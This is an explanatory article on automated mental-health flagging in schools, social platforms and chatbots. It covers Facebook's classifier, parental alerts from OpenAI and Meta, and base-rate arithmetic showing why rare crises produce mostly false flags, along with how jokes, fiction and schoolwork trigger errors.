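# Automated mental-health flagging: false positives, surveillance and who bears the cost of errors

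## How a person's writing becomes a mental-health flag

Automated mental-health flagging is the use of software to scan what people write and flag messages or people for possible risk of suicide, self-harm or another mental-health crisis. Schools run it on students' documents and emails, social platforms on posts, and AI companies on conversations with chatbots. A flag may only bring up a helpline number on the screen, or it may lead to police visiting someone's home.

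Flagging is hard because people who are not in danger use the same words as people who are. Facebook's engineers ran into this problem early, and Card (2018) recounts their stock example in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*: "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". A student who types "this exam makes me want to die" into a school document poses the same problem, and that message takes roughly the same route as any other.

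### From message to record

Gaggle, a company that sells monitoring software to American school districts, scans what students write or search for on school-issued laptops 24 hours a day, and on personal devices whenever a student logs into a school account, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation reposted by Value The Markets. In one incident that Gaggle advertises, a student wrote about depression and self-harm in an AI chat, and Gaggle could issue its alert before the student submitted the message.

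The software then gives the text a score, usually a number but sometimes a category, for how closely it resembles writing that people earlier judged to show risk. This score is easily mistaken for the probability that the writer will come to harm. According to Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018), the company's engineers trained their system on posts that friends and family had reported, together with reviewers' decisions about them. A high score therefore meant that a post resembled ones that had worried a reviewer.

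The system then raises a flag if the score is above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. A low threshold flags the exam message and thousands like it, while a high one leaves the student alone but also misses a person in real trouble who describes it in mild terms.

On some systems, a person then reviews the flagged writing. Gaggle's software sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the matter may be serious and telephone school officials if danger looks imminent. In *Beyond the Classroom*, a legal analysis of the company, Cai (2026) describes three tiers of flagged content: "violations", "questionable content" and "possible student situations", the last covering threats such as suicide. Cai also reports critics' complaint that low-paid contract reviewers have to get through hundreds of incidents an hour. At three hundred an hour, a reviewer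 has a screenshot and twelve seconds to judge each one, and may well pass the exam message along, leaving the school to work out what it meant. The school district in Austin, Texas, concedes in *Gaggle Student Safety Device Monitoring* that class assignments sometimes get past the trained reviewers and reach a campus as alerts, where counselors and administrators who know the student decide whether to act.

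The response varies more than any other stage. The student might see a list of support services, a counselor might call her out of class, or a parent might get a text message. In some districts the alert can go to the police.

Finally, the system keeps a record, typically of the text, the reviewer's verdict and any action that followed. Facebook kept posts that reviewers had cleared, such as the homework joke, and improved its software by training it on them. According to the case study *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*, it is unclear what else Facebook does with the information after each apparent crisis.

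### Three ways to score a text

The simplest scoring method is a keyword list, where the software flags any text that contains a listed word or phrase associated with suicide. "Want to die" would be on almost any such list, so the software would flag a message about an exam that contains the phrase. It would miss "Nobody will have to worry about me after Friday", which contains no listed phrase. Facebook started with phrases supplied by experts, then gave up on simple rules because people use the same words in very different contexts.

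A trained classifier learns its own weighted list of phrases from examples. Facebook's first one cut each text into short runs of words and compared how often each run appeared in posts that expressed suicidal thoughts and in posts that did not. Runs more common in the first group got a positive weight, and runs more common in the second got a negative one. A text's score is the sum of its weights. To take invented numbers, suppose "want to die" has a weight of +2.0, "this exam" has −1.3, and everything else has zero. A student's message containing both phrases scores 0.7, which would send it to a reviewer if the threshold were 0.5 but not if it were 1.0.

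A flagging model's accuracy depends heavily on the harmless examples used to train it. Facebook first used every ordinary post on the site, and the model caught too many jokes to be useful to reviewers. Card describes the breakthrough as the switch to a smaller set of posts that users had reported as possibly suicidal and that trained reviewers had then cleared. Many of these were jokes about homework, so the model could learn to tell such jokes from a cry for help.

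Facebook also used a second classifier to score the comments under a post, because friends often know more than the text reveals. Posts that reviewers judged to show imminent danger tended to attract comments such as "Tell me where you are", while less urgent ones drew "I'm here for you". A random forest, which combines the results of many small decision trees, then used both scores along with the hour, the day of the week and the type of post. The engineers later added neural networks, which represent words of similar meaning in similar ways and so can recognize phrasings that differ from the training examples. In the best-performing version, features drawn from text accounted for 80 percent of the feature importance, and circumstances such as reaction counts accounted for the rest. A sentence in a private school document has no comments or reactions to provide this context.

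The newest method is to ask a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to judge a whole conversation. The operator gives the model the exchange and a written instruction, for example to say whether the user shows no sign, some sign or acute signs of planning self-harm, and the model returns a category, perhaps with a reason. The model can take into account that the student spent the previous ten messages on organic chemistry. It can also, in principle, notice a slow decline in which no single message would score high. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognize indirect cues and warning signs that emerge over time (*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026). The drawback is that the wording of the instruction partly sets the threshold, which makes it harder to see and adjust than a number. Companies do not always say which method they use. Meta, for example,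 describes its detector for teenagers' chats only as "a dedicated AI system".

### The four outcomes

Whatever the method, each decision to flag or not to flag ends in one of four ways.

| | The writer is at risk | The writer is not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| **The system raises a flag** | Correct flag: the student means it, and someone finds out | False positive, or false alarm: the student was complaining about an exam |
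| **The system raises no flag** | False negative, or miss: the student means it, and nobody finds out | Correct silence: the student complains and goes back to studying |

Suicidal ideation, the clinical term for thoughts of suicide, ranges from a passing wish to be dead to active planning, and an operator has to decide where on that range "at risk" begins. That decision determines whether flagging a student who half means what they wrote counts as correct or as a false alarm. Real crises are also rare among the messages a system scans, so even a fairly accurate system can raise more false alarms than correct flags.

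### Where the systems run

School monitoring is a large business in the United States. Gaggle serves more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 districts, according to Cai. The company reports in *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* that its volume for the 2025–26 school year is 9 billion pieces of content. That is about 1,500 per student. The district in Vancouver, Washington, agreed to pay $328,036 for three years, about the cost of employing one more counselor. Gaggle's rivals include GoGuardian, and Gaggle advertises that it alone has a person review every alert. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that such software flags material for spurious reasons, and set out to demonstrate this with a project called Red Flag Machine.

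Facebook and Instagram have the best-known programme among social platforms. Instagram scans posts and also notifies parents who use its supervision tools when their teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time.

Not-for-profits and health services have also begun using machine learning to identify people who may harm themselves. On a peer-support service, where volunteers or other users answer messages, nearly every message concerns distress of some kind. Flags there serve more to decide who gets an answer first than to find the rare troubled writer.

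Chatbots are the most recent systems to flag users' writing. On September 29, 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who have linked their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that a teen may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see acute distress, they contact the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. The warning gives no specific information about the conversation, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, and said it preferred that to staying silent.

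Meta followed on July 16, 2026, with alerts about conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. They began in the US, UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised them to supervising parents everywhere by the end of the year. Meta said in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) that people would review every flagged chat before an alert went out, and that it would alert the parent even when the teenager's intent was ambiguous. So human review does little to prevent an alert about the exam message if the reviewer cannot tell whether the student was joking. The parent cannot easily tell either, because the alert leaves out the exact message, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*. Leaving it out protects the teenager's privacy but also keeps the parent from seeing that the complaint was about an exam.

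In November 2026, Google was building a similar feature for its Gemini chatbot but had not released it. In *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, Schenck (2026) reports finding banner text in the code of Google's Android app. The banner would tell the child in advance that a parent will hear about chats related to self-harm.

### Facebook's programme

Facebook (now Meta) has the longest public history of these companies, and its programme raised most of the issues debated later. The programme started in March 2017 as a limited American test of pattern recognition, announced in *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis, 2017). That November, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) announced its extension beyond the United States. The software scanned posts, the comments on them and live video.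 Until then, Facebook had relied on friends and relatives to report worrying posts, and many were reported too late or not at all.

When a reviewer agreed that a poster might be at risk, Facebook showed the poster helpline numbers and a prompt to contact a friend. If the danger looked imminent, Facebook could contact local authorities, who would carry out a wellness or welfare check (a visit to see whether someone is safe). Rosen counted more than 100 such checks in one month of 2017, and by September 2018 the total had passed 1,000. In a case reported in November 2018, a Facebook employee in Texas alerted police in the Indian state of Maharashtra to a 21-year-old man who had posted a suicide note, and Mumbai police reportedly went to his home.

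Meta now reports over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in the past year, a count that does not separate posts its software found from posts that users reported. The software's share is probably large, since it detected more than 80 percent of the accounts that the company escalated to local organizations and emergency services in the US between August and October 2020, according to Mosseri (2020), in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*. Neither figure shows how many police visits found a person in danger and how many were false alarms. Facebook explained the design of its classifier in some detail but resisted going much further. In MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, argued that too much detail could let people "play games with the system".

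The programme did not run in the European Union. In early 2019 Facebook told Ireland's data regulator, which supervises the company for the whole EU, that it wanted to bring the tool there and pass details of users at risk to police and voluntary organisations. The regulator's annual report, Data Protection Commission (2021), records concerns about the plan's legal basis and its safeguards for "special category" data, the sensitive information, including health data, that EU law protects most strictly. Facebook cited a public-interest exemption. The regulator suggested that it consult European public health authorities first, and Facebook agreed. Helen Dixon, the commissioner, called it a "project that needed further thinking and analysis" in The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021).

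Under the compromise of late 2020, the software could hide a post in the EU from recommendations, or delete it when the system was very confident that it broke the rules, but could not send it to a human reviewer who might offer help. The Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK* reported the explanation of Tara Hopkins, Instagram's policy director for Europe, that regulators might regard a reviewer's decision about whether to send someone support as a "mental health assessment". The regulator had no significant concerns so long as the sole purpose was content moderation. Someone in the EU whose post the software detected might therefore lose the post and get no offer of help, unless another user had reported it. The UK, by then outside the EU, got the full version in April 2022. Meta's *Suicide prevention* page now describes the technology as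 helping people "in many countries", without listing them.

### Why supporters want it

Supporters of flagging point out that people in danger often tell no one. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known how bad things were. Months later, the friend opened Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, in which Rottenberg had confided in a chatbot therapist named Harry. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a human trained to assess suicide risk, which a suggestion on a screen does not provide.

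Her case is unlikely to be isolated. OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". NPR calculates that this would be over 1.35 million people if the service has 900 million users. Young people may also find it easier to voice suicidal thoughts on social media than to their families or to professionals, according to *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, a research review by Shoib, Chandradasa and colleagues (2022). Supporters say that if warnings appear on screen, someone ought to be looking there, and that a few embarrassing phone calls to parents are acceptable.

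This is a strong argument for trying to detect risk but a weaker one for any particular system. The parent alerts would not have reached Rottenberg's parents, because she was an adult. Meta is building a way to contact emergency services about adults' chats as well, which would close that gap by using the most forceful response more widely. Shoib and colleagues found few quantitative studies of suicide prevention on Facebook and concluded that large, well-designed trials are still needed to determine whether its algorithms reduce suicides.

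The argument also assumes that people will keep confiding in software once they know it may alert somebody. The legal scholar Mason Marks warned in 2018 that Facebook users who feared a visit from the police might stop talking openly. Schenck similarly worried that a teenager who read Google's banner might keep quiet, so the software would have nothing to detect and the parents would learn nothing.

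## Why rare conditions produce many false flags

A flagging system can judge 99 percent of harmless users correctly and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. This happens when the condition is rare, as suicidal crises are among the people schools, platforms and chatbot companies scan. In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI compares its own problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

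### From accuracy to predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom a system flags. If 1,500 users are at risk and the system flags 1,350 of them, its sensitivity is 90 percent and it misses 150. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom the system does not flag. A system with 99 percent specificity has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, meaning it wrongly flags one in every hundred people who are not at risk.

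A parent or counselor who receives an alert needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct. This differs from sensitivity, which is the share of people at risk who are flagged. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, links the two and can be derived by counting.

Suppose a system scans N people. Let b be the base rate, the share of them who really are at risk, and let s and c be the system's sensitivity and specificity. Then bN people are at risk, and the system correctly flags s × bN of them. The other (1 − b)N people are not at risk, and the system wrongly flags (1 − c) × (1 − b)N of them. The PPV is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

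PPV = (s × b) / [(s × b) + (1 − c) × (1 − b)]

In terms of odds, the rule is that the odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a random member of the population is at risk, multiplied by s / (1 − c). This multiplier, called the positive likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the system is to flag someone at risk than someone who is not. The starting odds depend only on the population, so the same software with the same error rates can produce mostly correct flags on a psychiatric ward and mostly false ones in a high school.

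### A million users

Suppose a service has a million users, 0.15 percent of whom are at risk, and its flagging system has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. The system flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk. It also flags 1 percent of the 998,500 people not at risk, which is 9,985 people. Of the 11,335 flags, 1,350 are correct, so the PPV is about 12 percent and roughly seven flags in eight are false.

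A flag is still informative, since it raises the probability that a user is at risk about eightyfold, from 0.15 percent to 12 percent. But the starting probability is so low that a flagged user is probably not at risk.

Catching everyone at risk would raise the PPV to only 13 percent, because the false flags all come from the 998,500 other users. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, with sensitivity at 90 percent, would raise it to 57 percent. The table gives the PPV for several base rates at the same sensitivity.

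| Base rate | PPV at 99% specificity | PPV at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4% | 31% |
| 0.15% | 12% | 57% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |

The 0.15 percent figure is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI estimated that a smaller share of messages, 0.05 percent, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so the top row of the table applies to a system that judges messages one at a time.

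OpenAI's estimate itself comes from a detection system, so it is open to the same errors. The company warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improved, and the announcement does not include the detector's sensitivity or specificity. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector had a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, and flagged 0.15 percent of users. About 1,000 of the 1,500 users flagged in each million would then be false positives, and the true share at risk would be about 0.06 percent. With that share, the PPV in the worked example falls from 12 percent to about 5. The estimate also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out people who never state their plans explicitly.

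### Scanning the same person again and again

In the example, each user is judged once, but most systems score people's writing continually. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless messages, and a student who is in no danger writes 1,000 of them. If the errors are independent, she has about a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999^1,000). At Gaggle's volume of about 1,500 items per student in a school year, the chance would be about 78 percent at the same error rate.

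Errors are not independent, however, because people repeat themselves. A student who says every homework assignment makes her want to die will set off the same classifier repeatedly, while a classmate who never talks that way may go years without a flag. If 1 percent of users have a false-positive rate of 10 percent per message and everyone else has a rate of zero, the average is still 0.1 percent and the total number of false flags is the same as before. But all of those flags fall on 1 percent of users, who get about a hundred each.

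A keyword list makes the same mistake on the same phrase every time. Systems that remember earlier conversations could also carry a mistake forward. OpenAI, for example, now uses "safety summaries" of earlier context to help ChatGPT recognize patterns of harmful intent within and across conversations. If a summary misreads a joke, that error may affect how ChatGPT interprets later messages.

Some of the error is random. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health support chatbot. They had a language model judge 10,000 conversations four times each for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. It flagged 576 at least once, but more than half of those (318) in only one or two of the four readings. The verdict on those 318 depended partly on chance, since the text was identical each time.

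Two flags in a student's file would be strong evidence of risk if they were independent. In the worked example, a second independent flag would raise the probability of real risk from 12 percent to about 92 percent. If the second flag comes from the same habit of speech as the first, the probability stays near 12 percent. A record of ten flags may look like a pattern of crisis when it only reflects dark humor.

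### Predicting a death and recognizing a crisis

Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from predicting who will later die by suicide or harm themselves, which is harder than reading a message. Psychiatrists faced the base-rate problem in these predictions long before anyone scanned chats. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) recount in *Pokorny's complaint* that in Alex Pokorny's 1983 prospective study, 96.3 percent of the high-risk predictions were false positives, and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They argue that later prospective studies have found much the same.

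Machine learning algorithms still produce many false flags. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis in PLOS Medicine, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Most of the algorithms used health records, insurance claims or national registries. Specificity was high, at 91 to 95 percent. Sensitivity was below 50 percent in the cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, so the algorithms rated most of the people who went on to harm themselves or die as low risk. The likelihood ratios ran from 6.5 to 9.9, below the 10 that clinicians often treat as the minimum for a useful test. The PPV was 6 percent for suicide, 16 to 17 percent for self-harm and 9 percent for the two combined.

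Spittal and colleagues then calculated the PPV of an algorithm with a likelihood ratio of 10 in different populations. For suicide within a year in the general population, where the base rate is 0.01 percent, the PPV would be 0.1 percent, or one correct flag in a thousand. For suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, it would be 17 percent. It would reach 66 percent only for repeated self-harm in those patients, 16 percent of whom harm themselves again within a year.

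The data from Spittal and colleagues also show how misleading a PPV can be without its base rate. Walsh and colleagues (2017) reported a PPV of 80 percent for a model with a likelihood ratio of just 2.3, because 63 percent of the patients in their sample had attempted suicide. Simon and colleagues (2018) tested a much better model, with a likelihood ratio of 11, on some 3.6 million records in which suicide was very rare, and its PPV was 0.3 percent. Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias. They concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

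That conclusion does not directly apply to a system that reads messages. A message classifier has to recognize whether someone is expressing suicidal thoughts now, which a trained person can check by reading the text, whereas a prediction of death cannot be checked until later. A false positive also means something different in each task. If a man writes that he plans to kill himself tonight, gets help and lives to old age, flagging his message is correct for a system that recognizes crises but a false positive for one that predicts deaths. The 6 percent figure for suicide prediction therefore does not show how often an alert about a chat is mistaken. A classifier that recognizes suicidal messages well may still be poor at predicting which of the writers will act.

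### How accurate message classifiers are

Crisis detectors can have test scores that look close to perfect. Verily, a health-technology company, built a filter that uses a large language model to detect eight kinds of mental-health crisis, including suicide, psychosis and abuse. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors were Verily employees, reports a test on 1,800 simulated messages, half of which expressed a crisis. The filter missed nine crises and raised seven false flags, for a sensitivity of 99.0 percent and a specificity of 99.2 percent. The PPV was also 99 percent, which is almost inevitable at that sensitivity and specificity when half the messages are crises.

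The team then projected the PPV at more realistic base rates. They did the same with 794 messages from a dataset published by the chip company NVIDIA, on which the filter's sensitivity was still 98 percent but its specificity was only 86 percent.

| Share of messages that express a crisis | Projected PPV, Verily's simulated messages | Projected PPV, NVIDIA's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 38% | 3% |
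| 1% | 56% | 7% |
| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 5% | 87% | 27% |

The gap between the columns comes almost entirely from specificity, which depends on which harmless messages the testers chose. Verily's were about things like appointments, insurance and lab results, while 91 percent of its crisis messages were explicit, so almost any competent reader could tell the two apart. A student complaining about an exam is much harder to tell from a student in danger, and Verily's harmless set had no category for such complaints. The first column is therefore probably too optimistic for a school or a general chatbot. Even so, Nelson and colleagues concluded that false alarms rule out fully autonomous use where crises are rare.

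Live systems give a better idea of what happens in practice. In the Ash audit, clinicians who did not know the software's verdicts read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, a base rate of 1 percent. The language model had flagged all six, plus five harmless conversations, for a PPV of 55 percent. With only six real cases, the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 100 percent. The base rate may also be higher than on a general chatbot because Ash's users sought out a mental-health chatbot. With the same error rates at OpenAI's base rate of 0.15 percent, the PPV would be about 15 percent.

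Cerebral, an American online mental-health provider, did better. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe a detector for messages from Cerebral's patients to their clinicians. In October 2022 it screened 102,471 messages, 0.55 percent of which were potential crises. It caught about 98 percent of them, and 66 percent of its flags were correct.

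It did this in two stages. A list of 275 words and phrases first set aside every message that contained none of them, which left 9,795. Only 6 percent of these were crises, so about 94 percent of flags from the list alone would have been false. But the list had raised the base rate tenfold, and a trained classifier then scored the remaining messages. Across all messages, daily specificity was between 99.4 and 99.9 percent.

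Two other factors helped limit false positives. Cerebral's patients were writing to their own clinicians, and most people don't joke about dying in that setting. The team also counted a message as a crisis if it warranted a specialist's attention, including ambiguous ones such as "I need help" and "I'm so depressed". Under a stricter definition, some of those correct flags would have been false positives. The results also depend heavily on the mix of messages. In an earlier test that included harmless messages patients had sent in the week before a crisis, the classifier's specificity was 12 percent, meaning it flagged 88 percent of the non-crisis messages.

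### Where to set the threshold

Whether a system with a PPV of 12 percent, or even 66, is worth running depends on how bad each kind of error is. In a footnote, OpenAI accepts in principle that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It has also found that its classifier sometimes underestimates the severity of content, and has said it is adjusting its thresholds in response. Decision theory can help work out where a threshold should go.

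Let p be the probability that a particular person is at risk, given what the system has read. Let C_FP be the cost of a false flag and C_FN the cost of a miss, where cost means any kind of harm as well as money. Flagging the person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Staying silent is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

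(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent. If it is 5 times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17 percent.

With the same accuracy, the system in the worked example can be a large benefit or a net harm, depending on how much worse a miss is than a false flag. If a false flag counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 100, the system's 9,985 false flags and 150 misses add up to about 25,000 units, compared with 150,000 for having no system and missing all 1,500 people. If a miss counts as 5 units, the system's errors add up to about 10,700 units, compared with 7,500 for having no system.

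The ratio depends mostly on what happens after the flag. A helpline banner only briefly annoys a joking student, so a threshold of 1 percent may be reasonable. A police visit can seriously harm someone who was never in danger, so it needs a much higher threshold. Suppose a system puts the probability that the exam message reflects real risk at 3 percent. That is high enough to show the banner but far too low to send the police. An operator who uses one threshold for all responses will get at least one of these decisions wrong.

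When a case is missed, the relevant harm is what the response would have prevented. Counting the value of a life instead makes almost any number of false flags look acceptable. If a banner rarely changes what a suicidal person does, then failing to show it does little harm, however terrible the outcome.

At Cerebral, Swaminathan and colleagues used this method by asking six people, including clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, how many false flags they would review by hand to avoid missing one crisis. After discussion the group settled on 20, which implies a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8 percent. Specialists typically dealt with a flagged message within about a minute, so each false flag added little work. The typical wait before a specialist saw a crisis message fell from over nine hours to about ten minutes. But as an example of a false flag's burden, the researchers give extra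 work for reviewers, and they list no patients among the people they asked. A school or platform that considered only its reviewers' time would set its threshold too low for the people it flagged.

The formula also works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5 in 100 messages with a score of 5 percent really are crises, and often they aren't calibrated. Cerebral's training data contained 32 percent crises and its live messages about half a percent. Swaminathan and colleagues note that a mismatch like this inflates the scores and produces more false positives. The team's cut-off for the raw scores was 1 percent, not 4.8. Operators who use a language model's verdict instead of a number may have no probability to calibrate, but they can still adjust the threshold in cruder ways. In September 2025 Stamatis and colleagues sent clinicians any Ash conversation that the language model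 had flagged in at least one of four readings, unless Ash's own classifier had already caught it. Clinicians found no sign of risk in 231 of 276. In December the team required three readings out of four, and clinicians found no sign of risk in 33 of 68.

### When a low predictive value is good enough

Some researchers think critics make too much of low PPVs. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), Ross, Zuromski and colleagues simulated a suicide prediction tool for American adults with a primary care doctor and asked how accurate it would have to be to justify its cost. They counted a program as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health. One option was a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 a year per patient and was assumed to reduce suicide attempts by 17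 percent. This needed a PPV of at least 0.8 percent for predicting an attempt. Cognitive behavioral therapy, which cost $1,088 and was assumed to reduce attempts by 53 percent, needed a PPV of at least 1.7 percent.

At a PPV of 0.8 percent, about 125 people get phone calls for every one who would otherwise attempt suicide that year. The calls prevent roughly one attempt in six, so preventing one takes calls to more than 700 people. Ross and colleagues point out that medicine accepts similar odds elsewhere. American guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their annual risk of stroke passes somewhere between 0.6 and 2 percent.

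Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, build on this to argue that whether a PPV is too low depends on what the prediction is for. If a high-risk label does no harm and the help has other benefits, a low PPV may not matter. They would also rather give clinicians a calibrated probability than a label of high or low risk. The point about context follows from the cost formula, though Fazel has a stake in the debate because he helped develop one such tool.

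Spittal and colleagues answer that the economic case overlooks the people a tool misses. When sensitivity is below 50 percent, most of those who go on to harm themselves score below the threshold and do not get the help. They would rather give every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm a proper assessment and follow-up care. This makes sense for a hospital, which already knows who its patients are. A chatbot company can't assess hundreds of millions of users, but it could make help easier for all of them to find without flagging anyone.

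For flagging, the more important limit is that Ross and colleagues had no data from primary care on harms such as stigma, and their evidence that the treatments work came mainly from emergency patients, often after a suicide attempt. Their false positives got an extra appointment and an offer of help, which they could refuse, whereas a teenager cannot refuse an alert sent to her parents about her private conversations. The thresholds of 1 and 2 percent may be about right for offering someone a phone call, but they do not justify anything more forceful.

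### Are false positives "true alarms"?

Another defense of flagging is that people the software wrongly labels as suicidal are often struggling and may become suicidal later, so the alarm is still worth raising.

Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023) tested this in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* They used a long 1992 survey that asked 11,369 Norwegian adolescents about their mental health, families, schools and habits, including whether they had ever attempted suicide. The researchers used the other answers to train a model to identify those who had. They then checked what the false positives, the adolescents the model had wrongly classed as past attempters, reported two years later.

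When the researchers set the specificity at 60 percent, the false positives were about three times as likely to report a first suicide attempt in 1994 as the adolescents the model had correctly cleared. At 97.5 percent, they were about seven times as likely. At the stricter settings, the false positives were also more like the real attempters in their levels of depression, anxiety and loneliness.

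This is good evidence that some false positives deserve attention, but a high relative risk can still mean a low absolute risk, and Haghish and colleagues do not report what share of the false positives later made an attempt. A rough estimate is possible. If the 156 first attempts they count came from the whole follow-up sample, about 2 percent of adolescents with no earlier attempt made one in those two years. A sevenfold risk would then mean that, at the strictest setting, roughly 14 percent of the false positives made an attempt and about 86 percent reported none.

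The finding also depends on what information the model used. It drew on dozens of answers about lasting problems, and Haghish and colleagues expect false positives to be at risk only when a model is accurate, uses many such factors and has a high specificity. A classifier that flags "this exam makes me want to die" relies on one sentence, so there is little reason to expect the people it wrongly flags to be depressed or lonely. A chatbot operator that analyzes months of a user's conversations comes closer to the Norwegian model, and the argument may hold better there, though nobody has shown that it does.

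Even where it holds, a raised risk over two years justifies offering support during that time, but not sending police to someone's home tonight, because it doesn't show that the person is in immediate danger.

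## Ordinary distress, jokes and fiction mistaken for risk

People write about death and despair for many reasons besides wanting to die. They may be exaggerating, mourning, quoting a song, doing homework, asking how to help a friend or recalling difficult years they survived. A flagging system's error rate depends largely on how well it distinguishes such writing from signs of a crisis.

A written message is weak evidence of its writer's state of mind, and software usually has only the words. A clinician who meets someone in person can also watch how they sit, ask a second question and draw on months of history. Even so, a meta-analysis cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found that clinical judgment predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance.

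So few people are in danger that even a phrase they use ten times as often as everyone else will mostly come from people who are safe. People at risk also don't always use explicitly suicidal language.

### Writing that looks like a crisis

A teenager might type "kms if practice runs late again" to complain to her friends, using the abbreviation for "kill myself". A keyword list that included "kms" would flag the many people who don't mean it along with the few who do. Dark humor is even harder to classify, because a joke about suicide can also be sincere. *FigSIM* (2026), a dataset of suicide-related memes, labels which ones use metaphor, puns or irony. In the accompanying error analysis, Gemini 3 Pro did best at detecting suicide-related content, but it still found such content in some memes where the annotators had not, and missed it in others.

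Any reader who has only the text can mistake fiction for a real suicide note. "By the time you find this I'll be gone, and the dog will need feeding" could open a short story for an English class. A good writer makes an invented note sound real, so the evidence that it is fiction lies outside the note, such as in the folder where the file is saved or later in the story. Software could recognize published song lyrics more easily by looking them up, but a teenager may copy out a lyric because it expresses her own feelings better than she can.

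Schoolwork can contain alarming words because of its subject. A student who writes that "Ophelia makes no effort to save herself, so her death may be a suicide" is doing the assignment. A classifier that adds up the weights of phrases may give such an essay a higher risk score as it gets longer. *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation (Lurye, 2025), reports that Natasha Torkzaban, who graduated from Lawrence High School in Kansas in 2024, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

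Grieving people write sentences that are ambiguous even to those who know them. "I still set a place for Dad. I just want to be wherever he is" may express a wish to die, or may only mean that the writer misses him. Most bereaved people's sadness is neither a disorder nor a crisis, but some become suicidal. A gentle question from someone who knows about the death would clarify the meaning better than any improvement in the software.

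Sometimes a message describes a real danger to someone other than its writer. "My friend says she's going to kill herself tonight and I don't know what to do" is urgent, but its writer is not suicidal. A keyword system would flag the wrong person, while a system trained to look only for the writer's own risk might ignore the message. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a set of posts for testing crisis detectors, labels only the poster's own experiences and leaves out statements about friends. That makes sense for a benchmark about the person posting, but a school that used the same rule would miss the friend in danger.

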